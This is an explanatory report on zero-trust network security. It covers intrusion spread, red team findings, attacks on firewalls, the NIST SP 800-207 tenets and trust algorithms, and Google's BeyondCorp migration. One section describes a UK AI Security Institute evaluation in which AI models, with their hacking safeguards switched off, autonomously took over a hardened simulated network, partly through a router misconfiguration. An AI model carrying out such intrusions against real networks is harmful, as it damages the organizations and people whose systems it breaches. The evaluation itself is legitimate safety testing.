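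The intruder's reach shrinks much less. If it can take over every machine it connects to, and each machine can connect to 5 others, it may hold up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 machines besides the first after three steps, and up to 780 after four. The real totals would be lower, because in practice the lists of permitted connections overlap.

How much they overlap depends on the layout. If the machines are split into groups of six, and each machine can reach only the others in its group, the number of connections stays about the same, but the intruder can reach only five other machines. Few real networks can be that strict, because the servers that handle logins, backups and software updates have to reach nearly everything. The management program that Target's attackers may have exploited needs similarly broad access.

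Intruders also can't take over every machine. Cheswick's sweep of Bell Labs found a known hole in more than 300 of 1,300 machines, or about 23 percent. At that rate, an intruder in the flat network could take about 230 machines in the first step. In the divided network, each captured machine would lead on average to 5 × 0.23 = 1.15 others, and the intruder would hold about four after three steps. If administrators then repaired machines until fewer than one in five had a hole, each capture would lead on average to less than one more, and the attack would tend to die out. Dividing the network and repairing the machines work much better together than either does alone.

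This calculation treats each machine's weakness as independent of the others. If one administrator's password opens every machine, the figures return to 155 and 780.

More steps also give defenders more chances to notice an intruder. If they have a 30 percent chance of noticing each step, an intruder goes unnoticed 70 percent of the time when the attack takes one step and 24 percent of the time when it takes four. But someone has to act on the alarm, as Target's case shows.

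In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a comparison of two organizations that its red team had attacked at the same time with the same methods. A red team imitates real attackers. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organization caught the first malware and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, the real alarms were lost among thousands of false ones, and nobody responded. The red team read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

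At both organizations, the red team still took control of the whole Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions. At one, it began with a web application that still had its default passwords and could send email from an internal address. The team used it to send messages that seemed to come from colleagues, and so gained access to four workstations. It then exploited a badly configured service that let any user get a certificate, a form of digital identity card, in someone else's name. Checking identity at every resource would not have stopped an attacker with such a certificate, because the organization's own service had issued it.

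### Attacks on the boundary itself

The attackers at Target and OPM got through the network boundary with valid logins. Attackers can also take over the device that guards the boundary. In September 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03, which ordered federal civilian agencies to search certain Cisco firewalls for intruders. Attackers were using previously unknown flaws to run their own programs on the firewalls without logging in. They also altered the firewalls' permanent memory to keep their access after a restart or software upgrade.

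Firewalls and VPN servers are attractive targets for attackers. They have to face the internet, so anyone can probe them. They have flaws like other computers, but they usually can't run the security software that laptops do. An attacker who controls a VPN server can observe logins and send traffic into the internal network from a machine whose traffic is expected there. If the network trusts whatever is inside it, a single flaw in one of these devices can be enough to defeat its defenses.

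Braden and colleagues recorded the argument that a firewall gives neglected machines the best protection the organization has. That is true only while the firewall is better defended than the machines behind it. When a flaw in the firewall becomes public, the organization has to repair the firewall before attackers find it, much as sites without firewalls had to repair sendmail in the 1990s. A zero-trust design also needs devices that check traffic, and attackers can exploit those too, but compromising the outer device doesn't give them access to a database that makes its own checks.

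The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 1 December 2026, in response to a test whose results came out the same day. It told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### A faster intruder

The test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced AI models can do. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models did on the hardest, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

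This network had internal defenses. Its office, management and research systems had separate Windows account structures, administrators worked from a dedicated machine, and internal traffic was signed or encrypted. It had no deliberately planted weaknesses. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account, and its one goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

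Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models worked without human help and devised new techniques and tools when known ones failed.

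*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions of the models. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security fixes. But the network was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, so in those respects it may have been harder to break into than many real networks.

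The models also started with more access than the institute had intended. A mistake in a router's configuration let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and they used these to reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. The router let the traffic through because of where it appeared to come from, which is an old weakness of perimeters. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the models can break through a boundary, and much more of what they can do once inside.

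Networks that rely on attackers being slow are most at risk from faster attacks. The thieves who broke into Target took 18 days to get from their first login to most of the cash registers, and X2 took about two months to start copying the background investigations. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at 6:00 on a Friday evening would end before 9:30 on Saturday morning. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and the models did not have to avoid detection. But a company that reads its alarms on Monday, or installs fixes once a month, is assuming that an intruder will take longer than the model did.

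Dividing a network also gives defenders less time when the intruder works faster. Four steps that take a week each give them a month, but four steps that take four hours each give them 16 hours. Rules that close off a path altogether remain more useful than measures that only cause delay, because working faster doesn't create a missing connection. These rules can still fail, since the models found ways through services that the builders had hardened. To respond in time, defenders will probably have to let software isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for approval, a step that Target's team had avoided. With that setup, a false alarm could take a working server offline.

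Real attacks have begun to speed up as well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI, across several sectors. The attackers used AI agents that combined cheap models with software originally meant for testing defences. According to the agency, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper, which left organizations that had neglected the basics with less room for error.

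## What does zero trust require, and how is an access decision made?

The standard definition of zero trust comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. The guide defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request and with least privilege, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The aim is to reduce uncertainty in those decisions, since nobody can eliminate it. A zero trust architecture is one organization's plan for applying these ideas, including its components, workflows and access rules, so two companies can follow the same definition with quite different equipment.

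NIST has not revised the guide, and its website still listed the August 2020 text in early December 2026. NIST has published companion documents, including one on access between cloud services, released as a draft in 2023. Another, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, June 2025), describes 19 example systems that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. The 2020 text is still in official use, and GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (November 2026) audits federal agencies' plans partly against NIST's steps for moving to zero trust.

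### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues tried to define zero trust by what it includes, and arrived at seven tenets. Many earlier definitions focused on what it removes, usually the big firewall around the company. The table puts the tenets in plain words and groups them by what they require, but keeps NIST's numbering.

| Demand | Tenets |
|---|---|
| Protect resources | 1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource. |
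| Ignore location | 2. Secure all communication, in the office as much as on the internet. |
| Decide per session | 3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with no more privilege than the task needs. |
| Use changing evidence | 4. Base each decision on the current state of the user, program and device, and on behavior and circumstances.<br>6. Authenticate and authorize before allowing access, and keep reconsidering while the session lasts. |
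| Monitor | 5. Measure the security of every device that the organization owns or deals with.<br>7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, network and traffic, and use it to improve security. |

The first tenet covers printers, sensors and rented cloud software as well as databases. It may also cover an employee's own phone, if the phone can reach company data. The organization therefore needs an inventory of these resources, and a list of its users and their work, before it can write any rules. Gaps in these records mostly cause legitimate work to fail, because the system refuses requests when it lacks the information to evaluate them. AstraZeneca, which had 2,500 unexplained firewall rules, would have needed to do a lot of research to compile these records.

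Under the second tenet, a request from the office earns no automatic trust and has to meet the same requirements as one from a café. The fourth tenet still lets a rule consider network location, so a company can refuse requests from abroad. The Jericho Forum had taken the same position in 2007.

The third tenet is looser than the definition, which describes decisions per request. Under the tenet, access is granted per session, and a session can include many requests. If a payroll clerk opens a database at nine and reads 25 records, the system may run one full check or 25, depending on its design. Under the tenet, the check may also have taken place "sometime recently". This falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. NIST accepts some reliance on earlier checks to save time, and counts on the sixth tenet to limit the damage. Under that tenet, the system may check the clerk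 again after a fixed time, when she tries to change a record, or when her behavior looks unusual.

Under the third tenet, approval for one resource never carries over to another. Target lacked that rule, and attackers with a login for billing somehow reached the cash registers.

Encryption conflicts with the need to inspect traffic, a problem that Kindervag had left unresolved. Rose and colleagues want the organization to observe all traffic on its network but concede that it may be unable to read most of that traffic. In that case it should record what is visible, such as the destination, the time and the identity of the device. Those records can show that a laptop is sending data to an unfamiliar server at night, but not what the data contains.

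The guide calls the tenets an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. They also don't apply directly to anonymous visitors to a company's public website, because the company cannot tell those visitors which security fixes to install.

### One request from start to finish

The architecture separates the access decision from its enforcement, as the engineers at the 1994 workshop had suggested. A policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the resource and opens, monitors and closes the connection. A policy decision point decides whether the connection may open. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point. Some products combine the engine and the administrator.

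In the guide's main example, an employee wants to use a human resources database from an employer-issued laptop. The subject is the combination of the employee, the program and the laptop, so her password identifies only part of it. The enforcement point consists of an agent, which here means a small program on the laptop that handles its connections, and a gateway directly in front of the database.

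1. The employee opens the HR application. The agent sends her request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine consults its data sources. The identity system supplies her account and role, and a monitoring system reports whether the laptop has the latest security fixes and runs only approved software. Other sources supply the access rules for the database, logs of recent activity, and warnings about new attacks.
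3. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs its decision.
4. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a path between the agent and the gateway. This may include giving them a network address, a port and a key for this session only.
5. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted data begins to flow.
6. The connection ends when the employee has finished. The administrator can also end it early, for instance because the session has timed out, she has failed to log in again when asked, or a security alert has come in.

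The commands that set up the path travel on the control plane, a channel that is at least logically separate from the rest of the network and that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. The HR records travel on the data plane. Before step 4, the database does not accept a connection from the laptop and may not respond at all, so an intruder who scans the network for targets might never find it.

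The session key or token created in step 4 also needs protection. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show it has already passed a check. If a thief copies the token and nothing ties it to the original laptop, he can use the session without the password. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on how organizations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

Real organizations also have more than one decision point. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, said that rented online applications contain and enforce their own rules about who may see what. He said that zero-trust plans often leave these out, and that attackers have bypassed the official checks as a result. Soby's company sells protection for such applications, but his point follows from the design. A policy engine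 controls only the requests that reach it, and requests don't reach it when people can log in to an application directly.

Organizations can't always put an agent on every device or a gateway in front of every resource. An old database may not work with a gateway of its own, so a company might place one gateway in front of the whole data center. People allowed in for one database may then be able to see others they have no right to use. A second option is to replace the agent with a web portal, which suits contractors and employees who use their own computers. The portal can examine a computer only while it is connected, so the engine has less evidence, and attackers can find the portal and try to overwhelm it with traffic. A third option is to run approved programs in sealed compartments on the laptop and have the enforcement point refuse requests from anything outside them. This may protect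 the programs even if the rest of the laptop is infected, but somebody has to maintain the compartments on every machine.

### The trust algorithm

A procedure called the trust algorithm turns all this evidence into a decision. Rose and colleagues list five kinds of input: the request itself, the organization's records on the subject, the condition of the device, the minimum requirements of the resource, and intelligence about current threats. They don't give a formula for combining them. The organization may set the weight of each input, or a vendor may have built the weights into a proprietary product, in which case the customer may be unable to explain why the system refused somebody.

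A system can combine the evidence in two basic ways. A criteria-based algorithm allows access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource. A score-based algorithm gives each kind of evidence a value and allows access if the weighted total is above the resource's threshold.

The following scores are invented for illustration. A company awards up to 40 points for proof of identity, 30 for the condition of the device, and 30 for behavior that fits the user's habits. Email needs 60 points and payroll needs 85:

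*score = identity + device + behavior*

A payroll clerk logs in at her usual hour with her password and a code from her phone, on a laptop with all its security updates. She scores 40 + 30 + 30 = 100, which is enough to open both her email and the payroll. A week later, the laptop has missed an update, and its device score drops from 30 to 10. She now scores 40 + 10 + 30 = 80, so she can open her email but not the payroll.

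Under a strict criterion, her good marks elsewhere would not count. If the company requires a fully updated laptop for everything, she loses email as well, including any message from IT telling her to install the fix. If it requires one only for payroll, she gets the same result as under the score. Rose and colleagues recommend setting the criteria separately for each resource, which avoids much of the rigidity.

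The more serious difference is that a score lets one kind of evidence make up for another. In the table, the strict criteria for both email and payroll are a password with a phone code, an updated laptop and normal behavior.

| Case | Identity | Device | Behavior | Total | Score opens | Strict criteria open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | email and payroll | email and payroll |
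| Laptop missing a fix | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 | email | nothing |
| Password but no phone code | 25 | 30 | 30 | 85 | email and payroll | nothing |
| No proof of identity | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | email | nothing |

The last two rows show that a thief with the clerk's laptop and password can open the payroll during office hours, because the laptop is in good condition and the hour is normal, and that a thief with only the laptop can read her email without proving his identity at all. The company could raise both thresholds, but then small faults would lock out more honest users. A better solution is to combine the methods by requiring a minimum for identity first and using the score only for the rest.

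Scores also look more precise than they are. A total of 80 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that the clerk is at the keyboard. Simple addition also doesn't account for how one kind of evidence can affect another. Malware on a laptop can wait until the clerk has logged in and then use her session, so a bad device score should also reduce how much her login counts for.

But a score allows finer responses than yes or no. With 80 points, the clerk might be able to read the payroll but not change it, an option that Rose and colleagues describe for files. The score can also change with new evidence, without an administrator rewriting a rule.

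### Judging a request alone or in context

NIST calls a trust algorithm singular if it evaluates each request by itself, and contextual if it compares the request with the subject's recent activity. Either kind can base its decision on criteria or a score.

In the guide's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, but one day her account requests more than 100. A singular algorithm does not flag these requests, because she is entitled to make each one. A contextual algorithm may raise an alert. With the invented scores, her behavior score might fall from 30 to 10, which would lower the total to 80 and cut off her access to payroll in the middle of a session. In another of the guide's examples, an accountant tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognized location. The system might require stronger proof of identity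 before letting him in.

This is the alarm on bulk copying that OPM lacked, but an attacker can adapt to it. If the alarm sounds at 100 records a day and the real employee opens 30, an intruder in the same account can open another 50 a day without setting it off, or 1,000 in 20 working days. The limit slows a large theft, which helps only if something else exposes the intruder in the meantime.

Using context also takes more work, because the engine has to keep a recent history for every subject and the enforcement points have to report what people do after they are let in. Unusual behavior is often innocent. A payroll clerk may well open 100 records at the end of the tax year, and a system that keeps asking her to log in again will soon annoy her. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms but accept that an organization's equipment may not support them.

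The organization has to tune whichever kind it chooses. The guide suggests running new rules in a reporting-only mode at first, letting most requests through and logging what people normally do. Administrators then compare the logs with the rules and correct any rules that would have blocked real work. Even in this period, the system should refuse the most obviously dangerous requests, such as those that fail the second authentication factor or come from an address attackers are known to control.

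If an attacker is already on the network, as the same guide tells designers to assume, learning what is normal this way would make the attacker's activity part of the normal pattern. At OPM, a baseline recorded in 2014 might have included the intruders' activity.

### Three approaches

Rose and colleagues name three approaches to building a zero trust system. All three follow the seven tenets but rely mainly on different components, and a full solution has elements of all three approaches.

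**Enhanced identity governance** bases access rules mainly on the subject's identity. Any device may join the network, but only an account with the right privileges can open the payroll. The engine can also factor in the laptop's condition. This approach suits organizations that have many visitors, or that rent cloud applications where they can't install their own gateways. The drawback is that anyone on the network can look for targets or flood other machines with traffic.

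**Microsegmentation** puts the payroll server, alone or with a few related machines, in its own section of the network behind a gateway. The gateway may be a firewall, a network switch or software on the server itself. It needs a good identity system to tell who is requesting access, and it must be easy to reconfigure. An organization could do part of the job with packet filters like those of the 1990s, but the guide calls this "a very poor choice" because keeping their rules current takes so much work.

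**Software-defined perimeters** create a path through the network only after the engine has approved a request. The policy administrator acts as the network's controller, and the payroll server is unreachable until the administrator sets up the connection. The laptop's request to the HR database works this way. This approach gives the company close control, but it usually needs an agent on each device, which is awkward for contractors and other outsiders.

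The Target breach shows how the three approaches might differ, although nobody has established the attackers' exact route. Under identity governance, Fazio's account would have had rights only to the billing system. The attackers couldn't have used it to log in to a cash register, but they might still have exploited a flaw in a register they could reach over the network. Microsegmentation would have blocked that connection, provided no rule allowed the billing server to connect to the registers. A software-defined perimeter would have let Fazio's computer reach only the billing system, but if the attackers had then taken over the billing server, they could have used any connection that server was allowed to make. They could also have used the separate management program, with its default account, to get around any of the three.

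The 2025 guide from Borchert and colleagues adds a fourth label, secure access service edge (SASE), for a bundle of network and security services that a provider runs in the cloud. A remote employee's traffic passes through the provider's checks without first returning to the office. SASE is more a way of delivering the other approaches than a different idea about access. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* that CISA issued guidance on SASE in June 2026 as part of a series on zero trust. Trusted Internet Connections (TIC), the federal government's main perimeter program, began by sending agencies' traffic through a few guarded gateways. Its third version moves toward zero trust by letting agencies put the checks anywhere along the route.

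### Why "zero trust" is a misnomer

A zero trust architecture still relies on a good deal of trust. O'Reilly's *Managing Trust*, a chapter of the book *Zero Trust Networks*, opens by calling trust management perhaps the most important component of such a network. ISACA's *Who Put the Zero in Zero Trust?*, a professional journal article, suggests that the name may be a misnomer because people can steal credentials. It cites a report that 15 percent of cyberattacks use stolen credentials and proposes "85% trust" instead. That figure is not a serious estimate, since the share of attacks that use stolen credentials doesn't measure the share of logins that are genuine, but the objection is fair.

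Zero trust still involves trust, but makes it explicit, narrow and temporary. In the HR example, the employer trusts the employee and her laptop based on logged evidence rather than their place on the network. That trust covers one database and ends with the session.

Some implicit trust remains. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint move around the boarding area without being checked again before the gate. An enforcement point likewise has no control over what happens behind it, in the area they call the implicit trust zone. In a flat network of 1,000 machines, the zone behind the firewall contains all 1,000. With a gateway around the data center, it includes every machine in the building. With a gateway directly in front of the payroll database, it shrinks to one server, though the programs on that server may still trust one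 another. Designers therefore try to put the enforcement point as close to the resource as they can.

Virgil Gligor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his lecture *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (Gligor, 2022) that shrinking the trust zone does not achieve zero trust. He defined trust as belief in a security property without evidence, so zero trust would require full evidence for every security property of every component. A company can isolate a laptop completely and still have no evidence that the laptop is free of malware.

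In his view, full evidence would be impractical because of the cost, and for access control it is impossible. His example is a device's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware and that the buyer cannot read. A tester can send the device a challenge and check the answer and how long it takes. But any such test has some chance of missing malicious code, and repeating it never brings that chance to zero. Monitoring the device's messages can't rule out malware either, because malware can communicate rarely and hide what it sends.

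Gligor is right about the name, but his argument is weaker against the NIST guide, whose stated goal is only to reduce uncertainty. His more practical criticism is that trust zones depend on one another and can grow without anyone deciding to expand them. When a company installs an operating system update, it trusts the supplier's engineers and everything on the supplier's network. A gateway in front of the payroll server does not help against malicious code in an update that the server is supposed to install.

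The decision point must itself be trusted, as must the login service and inspection devices in Kindervag's model. The guide lists a compromised policy administrator among the threats to the architecture, and calls for monitoring both parts of the decision point and logging every change to their configuration.

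## How did Google do without a trusted internal network?

Google had built much of what the NIST guide describes before NIST wrote it. Around 2011 the company began its BeyondCorp project to move its staff off a trusted internal network. It described the work in a series of papers in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. The papers are all by Google employees, but they include frank accounts of what was difficult.

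### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered an attack on its corporate systems, now known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published on 12 January, disclosed that the attack came from China, that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, and that they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed one main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers apparently got into only two accounts, where they could see details such as subject lines but not the text of any email.

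The best-known account of the attackers' route comes from the New York Times, which relied on an anonymous source. As The Register (2010) summarized it, an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message, and the attackers gained access to the employee's PC. From there they reached the computers of an important group of developers at Google's California headquarters, and eventually the source code of Gaia, the company's password system. They reportedly took no passwords, but IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* noted the worry that they would search the code for flaws Google had missed.

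Google now presents the Aurora attack as the origin of its zero-trust design. *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* says the attack "changed everything", and in Aspen Security Forum's *Innovating to Meet the Challenges of Today–and the Threats of Tomorrow* the company admits that anyone who got past its network perimeter had "wide internal access". Earlier explanations were less dramatic, and the first BeyondCorp paper, Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014), does not mention the attack. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) lists staff who worked from home or on phones, contractors in the office who needed only a few systems, and applications that had moved to the cloud. *Helping global governments and organizations adopt Zero Trust architectures* (Manfra and Prieto, 2022) adds that attackers would periodically get hold of users' credentials whatever Google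 did.

These reasons are compatible, and the Jericho Forum had given several of them in 2004. Aurora may explain why Google's management was willing to pay for a project that took more than a decade.

### The parts of BeyondCorp

Google wanted every employee to be able to work from any network without a VPN, so it had to base access on what it knew about the person and the device.

Google started with a **device inventory**. Only managed devices, which Google buys and administers, can open its internal applications. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined data from more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software reported some of the data, such as installed updates, and staff entered the rest by hand, such as a laptop's owner. The hard part was working out which records described the same machine. One system might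 identify a laptop by its asset number and another by its hard drive's serial number, and a repair could move that drive to a different laptop.

Each managed laptop or desktop also has a **device certificate**, linked to a secret key that is ideally kept in a chip it can't be copied from. The certificate identifies the device's record in the inventory but grants no access by itself. Google therefore doesn't need a list of cancelled certificates, because it lowers a device's standing in the inventory if the key leaks (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016, *BeyondCorp Part III*). Phones use an identifier from the operating system or management software instead of a certificate.

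A **user and group database**, connected to the personnel department's systems, records who works for Google and in what role. It changes when people join, switch jobs or leave. The **single sign-on** system checks an employee's password and second factor against this database, then issues a short-lived token.

All requests for web applications go through the **access proxy**, a group of servers on the public internet. The proxy is what NIST would later call a policy enforcement point. It encrypts the connection to the user, logs each request, and removes the user's credentials before passing the request on, so the application can't reuse them. The proxy and the application also authenticate each other, so the application can verify that a request has been through the checks.

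The **access control engine** decides whether to allow each request. Some of its rules cover the whole company, such as one that bars devices with a low trust level from submitting source code. Others cover a single application, which may apply finer rules of its own. The central rules are useful in an emergency. When Google learned of a flaw in plug-ins that came with its Chrome browser, it wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes.

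Finally, Google sorts devices into **trust tiers**, and each application requires a minimum tier. Osborn and colleagues give examples of how a laptop's condition might affect its access:

| Condition of the laptop | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, fully updated, consistent records | The most sensitive applications |
| Missing some noncritical updates | Some business applications |
| Missing a critical update, or infected | Only services that help repair it |
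| Lost or stolen | Nothing |

A high tier is inconvenient for the user, who has to install updates within a few days and prove more often that she is at the keyboard, so Google tries to give each device no higher a tier than its user's work requires.

### An engineer in a café

Ward and Beyer's example is an internal website where engineers review changes to source code. It admits only engineers, and both the engineer and her device need the highest trust level. Suppose an engineer opens her Google laptop in a café and joins the wireless network.

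1. She enters the site's ordinary web address, which leads to the access proxy. Her laptop presents its certificate.
2. The proxy doesn't yet know who she is, so it redirects her to the single sign-on system.
3. She enters her password and second factor, receives a token, and returns to the proxy.
4. The engine checks that she belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level. It also checks that the laptop is a managed device in good standing and has a high enough tier.
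5. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes her request to the site. If one fails, it refuses.

The engine repeats the fourth step for each later request, but she doesn't have to log in again. In the office she goes through the same five steps, except that her laptop first sends its certificate to the office network, which places it on an "unprivileged" section. That section connects to the internet and a few basic services but has no direct route to the review site.

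An engineer working from a café is more likely to have trouble with the café's network than with Google's proxy. Many public networks show a sign-in page first, and this interfered with the browser extension that directed Google's traffic. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a fix in which the extension detects the sign-in page and prompts the engineer to switch to a direct connection until she has signed in.

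Suppose she has left her laptop at home and borrows a friend's. She can still reach the proxy, but the friend's laptop has no Google certificate. The proxy accepts the encrypted connection anyway, because otherwise her browser would show a confusing error. Even with the right password and second factor, she fails the device check and sees a page refusing her access. If she takes the friend's laptop to the office, the network assigns it to a guest or repair section. Her best option is to go to one of Google's self-service stations, where she can borrow a managed laptop for up to five days.

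A thief who has stolen her password and tricked her into revealing a login code gets the same access she gets on the friend's laptop. Unlike the simple score in the payroll example, BeyondCorp does not let good evidence about the user make up for an unknown device.

The design gives less protection when an attacker controls a managed laptop, as reportedly happened in Aurora, because the requests then come from an approved machine. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018), in *BeyondCorp*, acknowledge that advanced attackers try to exploit trust in a device, and call the company's computers "the new perimeter". Under BeyondCorp, the PC in China would have reached only the applications its user was allowed to use, but the attackers could still have sent their link to a developer who had access to Gaia's code.

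### Moving people off the old network

Most of the work was moving a running company to this design. Google could have closed off its privileged network one application at a time, but Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, judged that this would be hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work. Instead, Google built the unprivileged network in its final form and gradually moved devices onto it. Making all network equipment check certificates took years, and trust tiers could not determine where a device was placed until several years later.

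Google moved applications to the proxy in stages. At first, staff connected to an application directly in the office and through a VPN elsewhere. Next, staff outside the office used the proxy while those inside still connected directly. Finally, everyone used the proxy.

To find out what the new network would break, engineers sampled traffic from switches across the company and compared it with the network's rules. This gave them a list of connections the rules would block, which they could trace to particular users, devices and tasks. They also found services that had supposedly been shut down but were still running for no clear purpose.

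They then installed a simulator on employees' computers, which applied the new rules while the computer stayed on the old network. The project team chose groups by job, location or the applications they used, and each computer had to pass a series of tests:

- In logging mode, the simulator recorded forbidden traffic but let it through. The team looked for computers on which more than 99.9 percent of traffic over 30 days would have been allowed.
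- If the figure was above 99.99 percent, the simulator began to block the rest. Users who ran into trouble could switch back to logging mode.
- After another 30 days without problems, the computer was ready to move to the unprivileged network.

The second threshold allows only one part in 10,000 of a computer's traffic to fail. It is strict because a rare connection can be important, such as one that an accountant needs only at the end of the month. A 30-day test would still miss a task that comes up once a year.

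Once most browser-based applications were behind the proxy, this process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year. But it left new computers on the privileged network until someone had analysed their traffic, and it didn't stop people from creating new applications that relied on that network. Google therefore reversed the default and moved every device to the unprivileged network, site by site, except those of people whose jobs depended on applications that were not ready.

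New employees kept requesting VPN access because they had needed it in previous jobs. Google began explaining BeyondCorp at their orientation and automatically withdrawing unused access. Employees who went 45 days without using the VPN for anything that required it got an email warning that their access would end in 30 days.

### The applications that resisted

The proxy handled web traffic well, but many other programs expected a direct connection to a server. One was NFS, the file-sharing system that Wack and Carnahan had advised sites in 1994 to keep behind a firewall. Google had done so too, and now had to move employees' home folders to their own disks, with backups in the cloud. Some engineering design programs depended so heavily on NFS that they needed special solutions. Other programs could not present a certificate or had to contact a licence server in their own way. For these,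 Google built encrypted tunnels that first checked the user and device, then connected only to the servers and ports the program needed.

Applications that were not ready got exceptions. Osborn and colleagues reported in 2016 that each exception had an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) described a less orderly process, in which full-time employees had been able to grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known incompatible tasks. After the first successes, management lost interest in the remaining cases, the work on them was underfunded, and Google turned off the system that analysed traffic. Groups of dozens to thousands of people stayed on the privileged network, some of them in critical areas such as financial operations and physical security, and the BeyondCorp team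 understood less and less about what they needed.

The new network's own rules also had holes, which let any company device connect directly to printers, to other machines by remote login, and to an emergency chat service. Google eventually replaced these direct connections with a cloud printing service, a proxy for remote logins, and chat servers behind the main proxy.

The privileged network existed only in Google's offices, so when the pandemic closed them in 2020, many of the network's remaining users had to work through the old VPN. This compromise still based some trust on the network, but it gave Google a list of permitted connections, each with a known owner. It also let Google remove people from the privileged network, provided they kept using the VPN when they returned to the office. In 2023, twelve years after the project began, some tasks still depended on the VPN.

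Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that when a network grants privileges freely, one should "expect systems and users to become dependent on it". Some of the unsupported applications had worked only by accident, because the old network let almost everything through. An organization that removes such a network has to find and replace all these dependencies, including the accidental ones.

### Bad records and locked-out users

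Osborn and colleagues found typing errors, swapped identifiers and missing information in the inventory, often introduced during deliveries or repairs. Sometimes one record combined data from two laptops, and somebody had to inspect the hardware to separate them. They warned that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications. To catch such mistakes, they ran artificial records through the system and checked that each one received the expected tier. If a failure locked out the support staff too, a few trusted maintainers could restore an earlier state of the inventory.

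Cleaner records had a side benefit, because a larger share of Google's computers then had the latest security updates.

Refusals were also hard to explain. In 2017 the proxy served about 12 million denial pages a day, and an experienced engineer could take several minutes to find the reason for one. Google had roughly a quarter of a million computers at about that time, so the proxy served nearly 50 denial pages per computer per day. Most probably came from programs that kept retrying, or from outsiders, since anyone on the internet can contact the proxy. Escobedo and colleagues built a website that explained each refusal and how to fix it, for instance by joining a certain group. Explanations would also help attackers, so the site gives less detail to users and devices that Google trusts less.

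The change seems to have gone smoothly for most employees. Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp caused 0.8 percent of technical support issues at first and 0.3 percent later. It also caused 30 percent fewer support issues than similar changes at Google. These figures measure inconvenience, and they date from when Google still made exceptions for the hardest cases.

### The evidence on security

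Google showed that a large company can let its staff work over the open internet without a VPN for most tasks. But it had advantages that few others share. It could pay for years of work by its own engineers, it bought and managed its employees' computers, and it could rewrite much of its software. Peck and colleagues called Google "somewhat unique" in preferring browser-based applications wherever possible, which were the easiest to move. They believed an organization of any size could apply the lessons. That is plausible for a young company that rents all its software as web applications, but less so for a hospital or factory with old equipment it can't modify.

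The evidence that BeyondCorp prevented breaches is much weaker. Osborn and colleagues believed that it had "substantially improved" Google's security, but the papers don't compare the number or severity of intrusions before and after. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026), which introduced a successor called Beyond Zero, again described BeyondCorp as a success that had made users safer, but gave no figures. Google sells products based on BeyondCorp, so it has a commercial interest in calling it a success.

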